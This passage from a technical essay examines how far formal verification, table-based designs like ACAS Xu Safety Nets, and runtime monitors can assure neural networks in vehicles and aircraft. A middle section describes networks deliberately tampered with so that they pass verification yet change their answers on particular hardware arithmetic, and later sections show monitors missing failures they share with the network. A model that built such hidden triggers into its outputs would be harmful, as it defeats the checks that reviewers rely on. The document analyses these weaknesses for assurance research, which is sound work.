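The benchmark closest to a pedestrian detector used a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2. The property to be proved was that, under small pixel changes, at least one predicted box would still contain the right object with enough confidence. The best tool proved this for 66 of 72 instances, but the images were only 52 × 52 pixels. At that resolution, with a 60-degree field of view, each pixel would cover about 1.1 m at a distance of 50 m, so a pedestrian would be one or two pixels tall.

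### Wrong answers from the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track:

| Tool | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts include both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples. Only false proofs are dangerous, since anyone can expose a bad counterexample by running the network on it. Agate's developer blames its errors on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The single error by α,β-CROWN was presumably a bad counterexample too, because no tool established the right answer for that instance.

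A false proof is much harder to detect. The competition treats a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. All 200 proofs may be correct, but a program that printed "true" every time without analysing the network would have earned the same score. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools.

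SoundnessBench, another of the benchmarks, addresses this by planting counterexamples that ordinary searches have trouble finding. If a tool claims a proof for one of those instances, it is wrong, even if no competitor finds the counterexample. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark.

### Is it the right property?

A proof can be correct but establish the wrong property. Local robustness only requires the network to give the same answer near *x*\* as at *x*\*, and that answer may be wrong. If a detector misses a man carrying a mattress, a verifier may prove that it also misses him in all 10¹⁴⁶⁶ nearby images. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's answer is correct and provably stays the same in all nearby images.

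Certified accuracy is still a test-set statistic. The proof covers every small change to a given image, but the images are a sample, so mislabelled images and distribution shift can make the figure misleading.

A small range of pixel changes also describes road conditions poorly. In a simple model of fog, each pixel moves part of the way towards a light grey of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With 10% fog, a black pixel rises to 0.08, or about 20/255. That is far outside an *ε* of 1/255, and even outside 8/255, one of the larger values in the competition. Raising *ε* to 21/255 would include the fog, but also every possible pattern of noise of the same strength. The network might fail on a pattern that no weather produces, and that single failure would be enough to prevent a proof.

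A better approach describes the fog directly:

*x*ᵢ(*t*) = (1 − *t*) × *x*\*ᵢ + 0.8*t*, for *t* between 0 and 0.3

An engineer can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer. The verifier then has to cover one input, *t*, instead of 3,072 pixel values, and every image it considers is a foggy version of the original. (Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a useful formula would also need the distance to each object.)

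Several benchmarks use this idea for other changes:

- MetaRoom covers small movements of a camera in a room. The best tools solved 99 of 100 instances and proved 93 of them. But the movements are of the order of 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, much less than the vibration of a camera on a moving car.
- In the distribution-shift benchmark, a second network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks the classifier on all of them. Six tools solved all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and 8 violations.
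- In the cGAN benchmark, a generator with five inputs draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another part of the network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools solved 20 of 21 instances. Twelve were violations, in which the estimate fell outside the permitted range.

Proofs that use a generator cover only images the generator can produce. If it never produces a vehicle with its lights off, the proof doesn't cover such vehicles. A person can judge whether the generator's images are realistic only by looking at samples, and the proof was meant to avoid relying on samples.

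An engineer can vary the amount of fog from 0 to 30%, but no formula or list of numbers covers every new kind of vehicle that somebody might build in the next ten years. Defining *X* to include those vehicles is as hard as defining "pedestrian".

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training reduces an error calculated from bounds on the output, instead of only the error on the original image. This favours weights that keep the bounds tight, so more properties can be proved.

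Ladner and colleagues include results for six such networks. Each was tested on 10,000 images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image for α,β-CROWN to find a proof. These are four of the six:

| Images and *ε* | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
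| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, requiring robustness to changes of eight brightness steps instead of two lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 83.5% to 57.2%. A manufacturer would be unwise to accept so many more mistakes from a detector in return for a guarantee about changes people can barely see.

The two networks in the top rows also show how time limits affect the results. The wider one has a lower certified accuracy, but the verifier left more of its images undecided. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%, so we can't tell from these figures which network is more robust. Across all six networks, the verifier spent nearly 35 days of computing time on 2,994 undecided images without reaching an answer.

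### Does the proof apply to the device?

The proofs so far assume that the network computes with real numbers. A car's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it has to round. The order of the operations then matters. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 from left to right, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1

Graphics processors do many additions at once, and their order can vary between machines or even between runs.

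Suppose somebody adds the term 5 × (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 1) to the output of the worked example. In real arithmetic the term is zero, so the proof that *y* is never negative still holds. A device that evaluates the term from left to right in single precision gets −5, so *y* is −5 when both inputs are zero.

Szász and colleagues built this kind of trap into full-sized networks, which behave normally in theory but change their answers when they detect a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including those that round their own calculations carefully, because careful rounding protects only a proof about the theoretical network, not one about the network on the device. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that rounding errors could invalidate a verifier's guarantees.

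These attacks require someone to tamper with the network. In an honestly built network, rounding errors are usually small and matter only when the output is close to the limit. An engineer could allow for them by proving *y* ≥ 0.01 instead of *y* ≥ 0, if the total rounding error is below 0.01. To be sure of that, the engineer needs a bound on the error that holds for every order of operations the device might use. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for the deployed network are much harder to compute than guarantees for the theoretical one.

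A more practical solution is to remove the ambiguity by using fixed-point or whole numbers, as both papers suggest. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total stays within range, so a verifier can reason about the exact calculation the device performs. But the developer has to convert the network to coarser numbers and verify the converted version, since a proof about the original no longer applies.

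VNN-COMP also had to deal with rounding. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within *X*. If its output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. The organisers run the check on a fixed version of the software, so a borderline case could still come out differently on another computer.

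### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

A verifier is a large program with its own bugs. One remedy is to have the verifier output its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For the worked example, the proof would contain the two cases for *h*₁, the formula for *y* in each, and the reason *y* can't be negative in either. The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't need the verifier's method for choosing where to split.

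Checked proofs would also make it less important who wrote the verifier, because engineers would have to trust only the checker. Two researchers created Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant. It solved 3,108 instances in the main track with no recorded errors, but few engineers would want to certify an aircraft based on code that nobody has fully reviewed.

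Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. The records can become very large, because a proof that needed a million subproblems has a million cases to check. Checking a proof also doesn't remove the other limits, so the checker will accept a proof even if the property is wrong or the device rounds differently.

### From the network to the vehicle

A proof about a network doesn't cover the sensors that supply its inputs or the software that uses its outputs. In the motorway example, suppose a verifier has proved that the car never moves left while the input shows a vehicle there. If the radar misses a motorcycle, the input shows an empty lane, and the network can steer the car into the motorcycle without violating the property. Such a proof also couldn't have ruled out the school bus fault at Waymo, because that fault came from the way two functions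 interacted.

Engineers can extend the proof by treating the network and its surroundings as one system. They write the physics as a formula or a second network, which predicts the next state of the vehicle from its current state and the controller's command. Then they try to prove a property called forward invariance:

for every state *s* in a safe set *S*, the next state is also in *S*

If the vehicle starts in *S*, it is still in *S* after one step, therefore after two, and so on. A proof about a single step thus covers a journey of any length, which no finite set of simulated drives can do.

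The 2026 competition included 12 networks of this type, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, with six proofs and six violations. Another benchmark concerned the stability of a controller for a simulated drone. Two tools solved all 80 of its instances and proved 68.

These systems are small. The networks in the first benchmark have between 1,000 and 4,000 weights, and none of them processes camera images. The proof for the drone uses a small network trained to approximate its motion in two dimensions, so it applies only to that approximation. A gust of wind that the approximation leaves out could still make the real drone unstable. To extend the guarantee to the real drone, engineers would have to bound the approximation's error and repeat the proof with that error included. They can measure the error in flight tests, but only under the conditions they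 test.

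## What changes when the correct answer is known for every input?

Engineers have something close to a list of the correct answers for every input in aircraft collision avoidance, which nobody can write for camera images. ACAS X is a family of systems that detect an impending collision and advise a manoeuvre. A large table gives the best advisory for each combination of a few variables, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its heading. The table is both the requirement and the test oracle, so engineers who replace it with a neural network can check the network against every entry.

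### Where the table comes from

Engineers calculate the table from a Markov decision process, a model in which the situation changes from one second to the next, partly by chance and partly because of the chosen action. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the method for two simplified open-source systems. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) advises climbs and descents. The score of advisory *a* in state *s* is

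*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *R* is the immediate reward or penalty, *T* is the probability of reaching state *s*′ one second later, and *γ* discounts future rewards and penalties. The maximum is over the advisories *a*′ available in *s*′. A computer sets all scores to zero and recalculates them until they settle. The system then issues the advisory with the highest score.

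For example, suppose the system subtracts 1 point for a near mid-air collision and 0.01 for an alert. If the chance of a near collision is 50% without an alert and 25% after a "climb" alert, the expected scores are −0.5 and −0.26, so the system issues the alert. If the chances are 0.4% and 0.1%, the scores are −0.004 and −0.011, so it does not issue the alert.

The table grows quickly because it needs an entry for every combination of values. VCAS uses 65 relative altitudes, 39 vertical rates for each aircraft, 41 times until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and 9 previous advisories. That makes 36.5 million states with nine scores each, which take up 1.22 GB.

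ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, is larger. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026), a German Aerospace Center study, reports that the raw calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned its horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 GB. The latest versions of one common flight management computer have only 512 MB of memory. Newer equipment can get around this limit. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, is already in service and is replacing its predecessor as airlines renew their avionics.

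### Compressing the table

For ACAS Xu, researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and five outputs, one score per advisory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the networks together have about 600,000 weights and take up less than 3 MB.

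An error in a score matters only if it changes which advisory scores highest. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained their networks with a heavier penalty for errors that could change the top advisory. For VCAS, the penalty for scoring a wrong advisory too high is at least 40 times the penalty for scoring it too low by the same amount. The penalty for scoring the best advisory too low is at least 320 times the penalty for scoring it too high.

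The VCAS networks chose the table's advisory 94.9% of the time and took up 103 KB. They handle only intruders in level flight, which account for one thirty-ninth of the table, or about 32 MB. The fair comparison is with that part of the table, a reduction of roughly 300-fold. Comparing the networks with the whole table would overstate the reduction as 12,000-fold.

A network that disagrees with the table isn't always wrong. In a simulated encounter in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), a network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision. The table used the nearest stored state, while the network varied smoothly between states.

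### Ten properties of the early networks

Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. "Clear of conflict" means that the system advises no manoeuvre:

| Property | Networks | Held | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
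| same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| intruder just ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| slower intruder just ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| intruder nearby on the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
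| large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| three others | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 produced a proof, and the checks that finished took about ten days of computing time. The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable because the property was wrong. It didn't allow for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The violation after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

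Even the proofs establish little about safety. The third property covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead, with both aircraft flying towards each other at 960 ft/s or more. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second. In that time, the strongest available turn, 3° per second, moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 ft. The network's answer is sensible but comes too late to prevent the collision.

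### Do the aircraft stay apart?

Closed-loop verification includes the aircraft's motion and the whole sequence of advisories, so engineers can check whether a collision is possible instead of whether one output is right. An intermediate approach is to calculate the region in which each advisory is safe and check whether a network ever issues it outside that region. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues did this for early VCAS networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) and found thousands of unsafe advisories.

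Julian and Kochenderfer then traced all possible encounters forward in time, using deliberately generous bounds on what the networks and aircraft could do. They proved that both HCAS and VCAS networks could avoid near mid-air collisions if the aircraft stayed within stated limits on acceleration and turn rate. The proof failed with wider limits. These networks did not match the table everywhere, so a network can be safe without matching the table exactly.

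Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible collision, defined as a state in which the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and at the same altitude. For each, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the positions from which the network would have issued the advisory needed for that movement, and repeated the step. If a path leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where the system becomes active, the collision can happen.

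To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. They then replayed each collision on the original networks, without rounding, to see whether it still happened.

Their assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They still found collisions in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. The two values describe the same direction, but the network treats them as opposite ends of a scale. (Christensen and colleagues suspect that this jump also causes errors in HCAS, and suggest giving the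 network the angle's sine and cosine instead.)

Bak and Tran checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. That proof doesn't cover the original networks, which don't round. They also found a collision at speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and it happened without rounding too.

Random simulation found fewer kinds of failure than the backward search. With both aircraft at the same altitude, it produced an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. Across 150 million such encounters, the aircraft using the system flew no faster than 452 ft/s in any collision, while the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 882 ft/s.

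These results don't show that compression caused the collisions, because Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the table. In one case, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but a collision still followed. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or a "do not turn" advisory, and either would probably require changes to the table too.

No system can guarantee separation from a faster intruder that is trying to collide. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) therefore focuses on guarantees about the probability of a collision.

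### Safety Nets

If engineers accept the table as the specification, they can make a system match it exactly, even with an imperfect network. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, introduced such a design, called a Safety Net. In the version that Christensen and colleagues built for HCAS and VCAS, it works like this:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the table. There is no held-out test set, because no other inputs exist for which the networks would need to generalise. Memorising the data is the aim.
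2. Run the networks on every entry and compare their advisories with the table's.
3. Store every entry where the two disagree, with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, round the current state to the nearest entry and look for it among the stored disagreements. If it is there, issue the stored advisory. Otherwise, run the network.

Each HCAS network covers 53,792 states and gets about 190 of them wrong on average. The stored entries correct all of these errors, so the network's accuracy affects only how much memory the system needs. A network with random weights would be equally safe, but the system would have to store most of the table alongside it.

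Damour and colleagues divided the states into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check whether the advisories a network could give anywhere in each box, rather than at single points, were consistent with the table's. If the tools couldn't confirm this, the system stored the table's entries for that box. The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only aircraft at the same altitude.

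Christensen and colleagues varied the number of layers, their width and the activation function. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each, and ReLUs performed better than two newer alternatives. The final systems represented at least 97% of the entries correctly without the stored corrections. Computing each advisory took less than 60 microseconds on a workstation, while ACAS X needs only one per second.

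### Is the result really smaller?

The study reports a size reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But it compares both systems with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, not with their own, much smaller tables. The last two rows below give the sizes of two tables for the same states, one with every score and one with only the best advisory, at one byte each. (A MiB is about 1.05 MB.)

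| | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| states | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| stored disagreements | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| size of the Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| reduction from 4 GiB | 860-fold | 18-fold |
| table of all scores | 41 MiB | 1,250 MiB |
| list of best advisories | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

The Safety Nets are only about nine and six times smaller than their own score tables. They are also larger than a plain list of the best advisories, which needs no neural network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. But half a byte is enough to record which of the nine possible advisories is best, so the plain list could shrink to 17 MiB.

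A plain list omits the scores, which ACAS X uses to choose an advisory when there are several intruders. But these Safety Nets omit them too, because Christensen and colleagues trained the networks to output only the best advisory.

Savings might be greater for the full systems, but nobody has shown this. HCAS fixes both aircraft speeds at 200 ft/s, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to about 1,013 ft/s. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each network in a full-scale ACAS Xu would cover about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for an HCAS network. With 40 networks and the same 0.35% error rate, the system would have to store about 170 million disagreements. Even at 13 bytes each, the compact size estimated for HCAS, they would take up more than 2 GB. Larger networks might make fewer errors, but they would also need more memory.

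### Between the grid points

An aircraft in flight is almost never exactly at one of the table's grid points. HCAS has entries for distances of 1,000 and 1,500 ft and for bearings every 9°. If an intruder is 1,200 ft away at a bearing of 13°, the Safety Net issues the advisory for 1,000 ft and 9°. That advisory is certain to match the table's entry there, but nobody has checked whether it is also right for the intruder's actual position.

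Without rounding, the comparison would guarantee even less, because a network can match the table at 1,000 ft and 1,500 ft and still advise a turn in the wrong direction at 1,200 ft. Damour's boxes cover the space between the grid points, so that result is stronger in this respect, but it applies to a narrower range of encounters. Rounding also removes the smoothness that let a network outperform the table in the 2018 simulation.

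### Is the table right?

Verifying that the network agrees perfectly with the table doesn't validate the table itself. The table's scores depend on the penalties its designers chose and on their model of how aircraft move. The HCAS table assumes that the intruder turns at no more than 1° per second, but a standard-rate turn, which is routine in aviation, is 3° per second. If the table's advice is wrong for an intruder turning that fast, a Safety Net will reproduce the mistake.

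Closed-loop analysis can reveal such mistakes because it tests the advice against the aircraft's motion instead of against the table. But the analysis, like the table, depends on a model of that motion. If engineers use the same assumptions for both, the analysis can miss a manoeuvre that the table also failed to account for.

### Why cameras have no such table

The method depends on having few inputs. A table for a pedestrian detector that takes 150,528 pixel values, each with 256 levels, would need about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ entries. Even if every value were rounded to 0 or 1, it would need about 10⁴⁵³¹³. A computer can calculate the collision avoidance scores from a model, but a person would have to look at each image to decide whether it shows a pedestrian.

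Engineers can still separate perception from decisions. One network could estimate distances and speeds from the camera images, and a table or Safety Net could choose the manoeuvre from those few numbers. They could then check every entry in the decision part, but they could not check the perception network this way.

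## Can monitoring in operation cover what testing missed?

When engineers can't check every output of a neural network that processes camera images before release, they can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system while it runs and triggers a fallback, such as braking, when a check fails. The monitor must detect problems in time, and the fallback must be safe, but the monitor doesn't have to interpret every image correctly.

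### The Simplex pattern

Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast, unproved one. The system runs the fast program, then a short routine goes through the result once to check that it is in order. Other verified code lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program, because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

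It is often impossible to tell whether a steering command to a moving vehicle is correct. The Simplex architecture instead checks whether a simple, verified controller could still keep the vehicle safe after the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

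The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

This approach is particularly useful for neural networks because engineers can retrain the main controller and keep the same monitor and fallback without repeating the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the approach is meant to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

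### How early must the switch come?

A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident.

Suppose a network drives a car at *v* = 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and the fallback brakes at *b* = 6 m/s². The monitor checks every *δ* = 0.1 s, the brakes take *τ* = 0.5 s to act, and the network can accelerate the car at up to *a* = 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car passes one check and accelerates until the next:

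switching distance = *vδ* + ½*aδ*² + *v*′*τ* + *v*′²/(2*b*), where *v*′ = *v* + *aδ*

| Assumptions | Distance at which the fallback must take over |
| --- | --- |
| brakes act at once and the monitor checks continuously | 75 m |
| brakes take 0.5 s to act | 90 m |
| the network may also accelerate for 0.1 s before the next check | 95 m |
| the same on a slippery road, where the brakes manage only 3 m/s² | 171 m |

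*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same kind of margin in general terms, with engineers shrinking the safe region by the furthest the system could move in one time step. The margin can be too small if its assumptions are wrong. If the monitor assumes a dry road when the road is slippery, and waits until the car is 95 m from the lorry, the car hits the lorry at about 77 km/h.

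### What can a monitor check?

Some monitors place limits on the network's output. The braking rule is one example, and it needs a stated safe distance and a model of how the car moves. Other rules check whether a detector's output is plausible, for instance whether an object changes class or vanishes between two frames. Such a rule could have flagged Uber's software when it kept reclassifying the woman with the bicycle. But a network that never detects a pedestrian can pass, because an empty road is a plausible output.

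A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares each input with the training data to look for distribution shift. Engineers have to specify what to compare and how unusual an input may be. The detector can't catch mistakes on ordinary-looking images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image can look valid and produce a confident answer even when the internal features the network normally relies on are missing. It proposes a monitor that checks for those features directly.

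A monitor can compare the network's output with a second sensor or model. Engineers specify how much disagreement to tolerate and for how long. The Airbus A310 uses two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much after a set delay. The comparison doesn't require knowing which program is right, but it fails when both make the same mistake.

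### How well do detectors of unfamiliar inputs work?

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a fairly strict standard of how closely the box it drew had to match the runway.

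One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain (ODD). Another measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training set. The third compared the network's internal values with those recorded for correct detections in training.

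| Monitor | Images rejected | Network errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| position and attitude | 21% | 23% |
| image properties | 19% | 20% |
| values inside the network | 11% | 20% |
| all three | 41% | 48% |

Rejecting 19% of the images at random would catch about 19% of the errors, so the image-property detector was hardly better than chance. The monitor inside the network was nearly twice as good as chance. All three together wrongly rejected 31% of the images, and the network was still wrong on 17.7% of those they accepted.

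The researchers then altered the images to see how the monitors coped with poor conditions. These are results for the image-property detector:

| Alteration | Network wrong | Errors the detector missed | Images rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 20% | 80% | 19% |
| frosted blur, mild | 27% | 81% | 20% |
| frosted blur, medium | 39% | 85% | 19% |
| frosted blur, strong | 41% | 30% | 72% |
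| defocus blur, mild | 25% | 70% | 34% |
| defocus blur, medium | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| fog, mild | 24% | 63% | 40% |
| fog, strong | 29% | 4% | 95% |

Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the detector rejected no more images, presumably because this blur has little effect on the four properties the detector measures. In strong fog, the network was still right on 71% of the images, but the detector rejected nearly all the images. Under medium defocus blur, the detector caught every error only because it rejected every image.

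Dario and colleagues chose a simple detector to illustrate the method, so better ones may exist. They also judged each image separately, although a monitor could combine the many images from a real landing. Still, they conclude that their monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes a more general trade-off in which detectors that are more sensitive to subtle changes in content are less tolerant of harmless noise.

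### Can engineers multiply the failure rates?

Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 cases and its monitor misses 1 failure in 100. The chance of an undetected failure is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This is correct only if the tester measured the monitor's miss rate on the network's failures. A miss rate measured on ordinary cases can be far too low.

For example, suppose the monitor is a second network that is wrong in 1% of all cases, and that 1% of cases are hard for both networks, perhaps because the pedestrian is half hidden. The monitor raises an alarm when the two networks disagree, so it misses the failures they share. Among 100,000 cases:

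| | Cases | First network wrong | Second network wrong | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| easy | 99,000 | 10 | 500 | 0.05 |
| hard | 1,000 | 90 | 500 | 45 |
| total | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | about 45 |

The networks fail independently within each row, and their overall failure rates are as low as before. But 45 failures go undetected instead of one, a rate of about 1 in 2,200. If the second network were wrong on every case the first gets wrong, the rate would be 1 in 1,000 and the monitor would be useless.

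Something close to this happened with ordinary programs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, counted 1,255 inputs out of a million on which two or more of their 27 programs failed, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. One program failed only 323 times, and another, written at a different university, failed on every one of those inputs. The second program was wrong on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, so on paper it looked like an excellent check on the first. (The two may sometimes have given different wrong answers, which a comparison would have detected.)

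Newer results also show shared failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that majority voting among programs written by language models achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would give. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found correlated errors among networks that process data from the same sensor. A monitor that uses a network's internal values can also share that network's failures. In the runway experiment, such a monitor missed 80% of the errors on unaltered images and 94% under the strongest noise.

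A tester needs about 300 network failures, all caught by the monitor, to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1 failure in 100. If the network fails once per 1,000 cases, that takes about 300,000 cases. By the 3/*n* rule, 300,000 cases without an undetected failure would directly demonstrate the combined rate of 1 undetected failure in 100,000 cases, so splitting the claim into a network failure rate and a monitor miss rate saves no testing. A search tool could find failures faster, but the monitor might catch a different share of those than of failures that occur naturally.

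The braking rule avoids this problem because engineers can prove that it catches every dangerous command. The proof assumes that the monitor is given the correct distance to the lorry.

### What if perception has no simple check?

A monitor that gets its distances from the same camera network that drives the car will calculate that the road is clear if that network misses a lorry. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that monitors often need machine-learned perception themselves. A short program can't confirm that nobody is in an image the way it can confirm that a list is sorted.

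Another sensor can help. For example, a radar can measure the distance to an obstacle without classifying it, which is enough for the braking rule. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) objects to the usual practice of merging camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the surroundings, because the sensors then overlap without being independent. It proposes two separate channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely on its own. The radar and lidar channel would then keep working if mud covered the camera lens, and the camera channel would be unaffected by a metal plate that confused the radar.

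Separate sensors can still fail from the same cause. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a calibration fault can shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor appears healthy, and a software fault can freeze or delay the data before the system combines it. A heavy snowstorm could presumably degrade all the sensors at once.

### What if there is no safe fallback?

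Two programs control railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden, and the signals turn red if the programs disagree. This works because a stopped train is normally safe. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest it could fly in a safe circle instead, but that requires enough height, fuel and free airspace.

A car can stop, but stopping suddenly in fast traffic is dangerous. Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s because of a false alarm, and another car is following one second behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car needs a gap of 45 m but has only 30 m, so it hits the first car at a relative speed of about 9 m/s.

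Even a low rate of false alarms can cause such crashes. At 30 frames a second, one false alarm per 100,000 frames means about one an hour. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists monitors that trigger too readily as one way this design can fail. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car brakes, but each extra frame uses up some of the distance the braking rule was meant to preserve.

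The fallback can also be the wrong action, as when Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman along while pulling over to clear the road.

### Narrowing the ODD

Engineers can answer both objections by using the system only where a simple check and a safe fallback exist. Bloomfield and Rushby list very small operational design domains (micro-ODDs) as one way to reduce the trust needed in the learned component.

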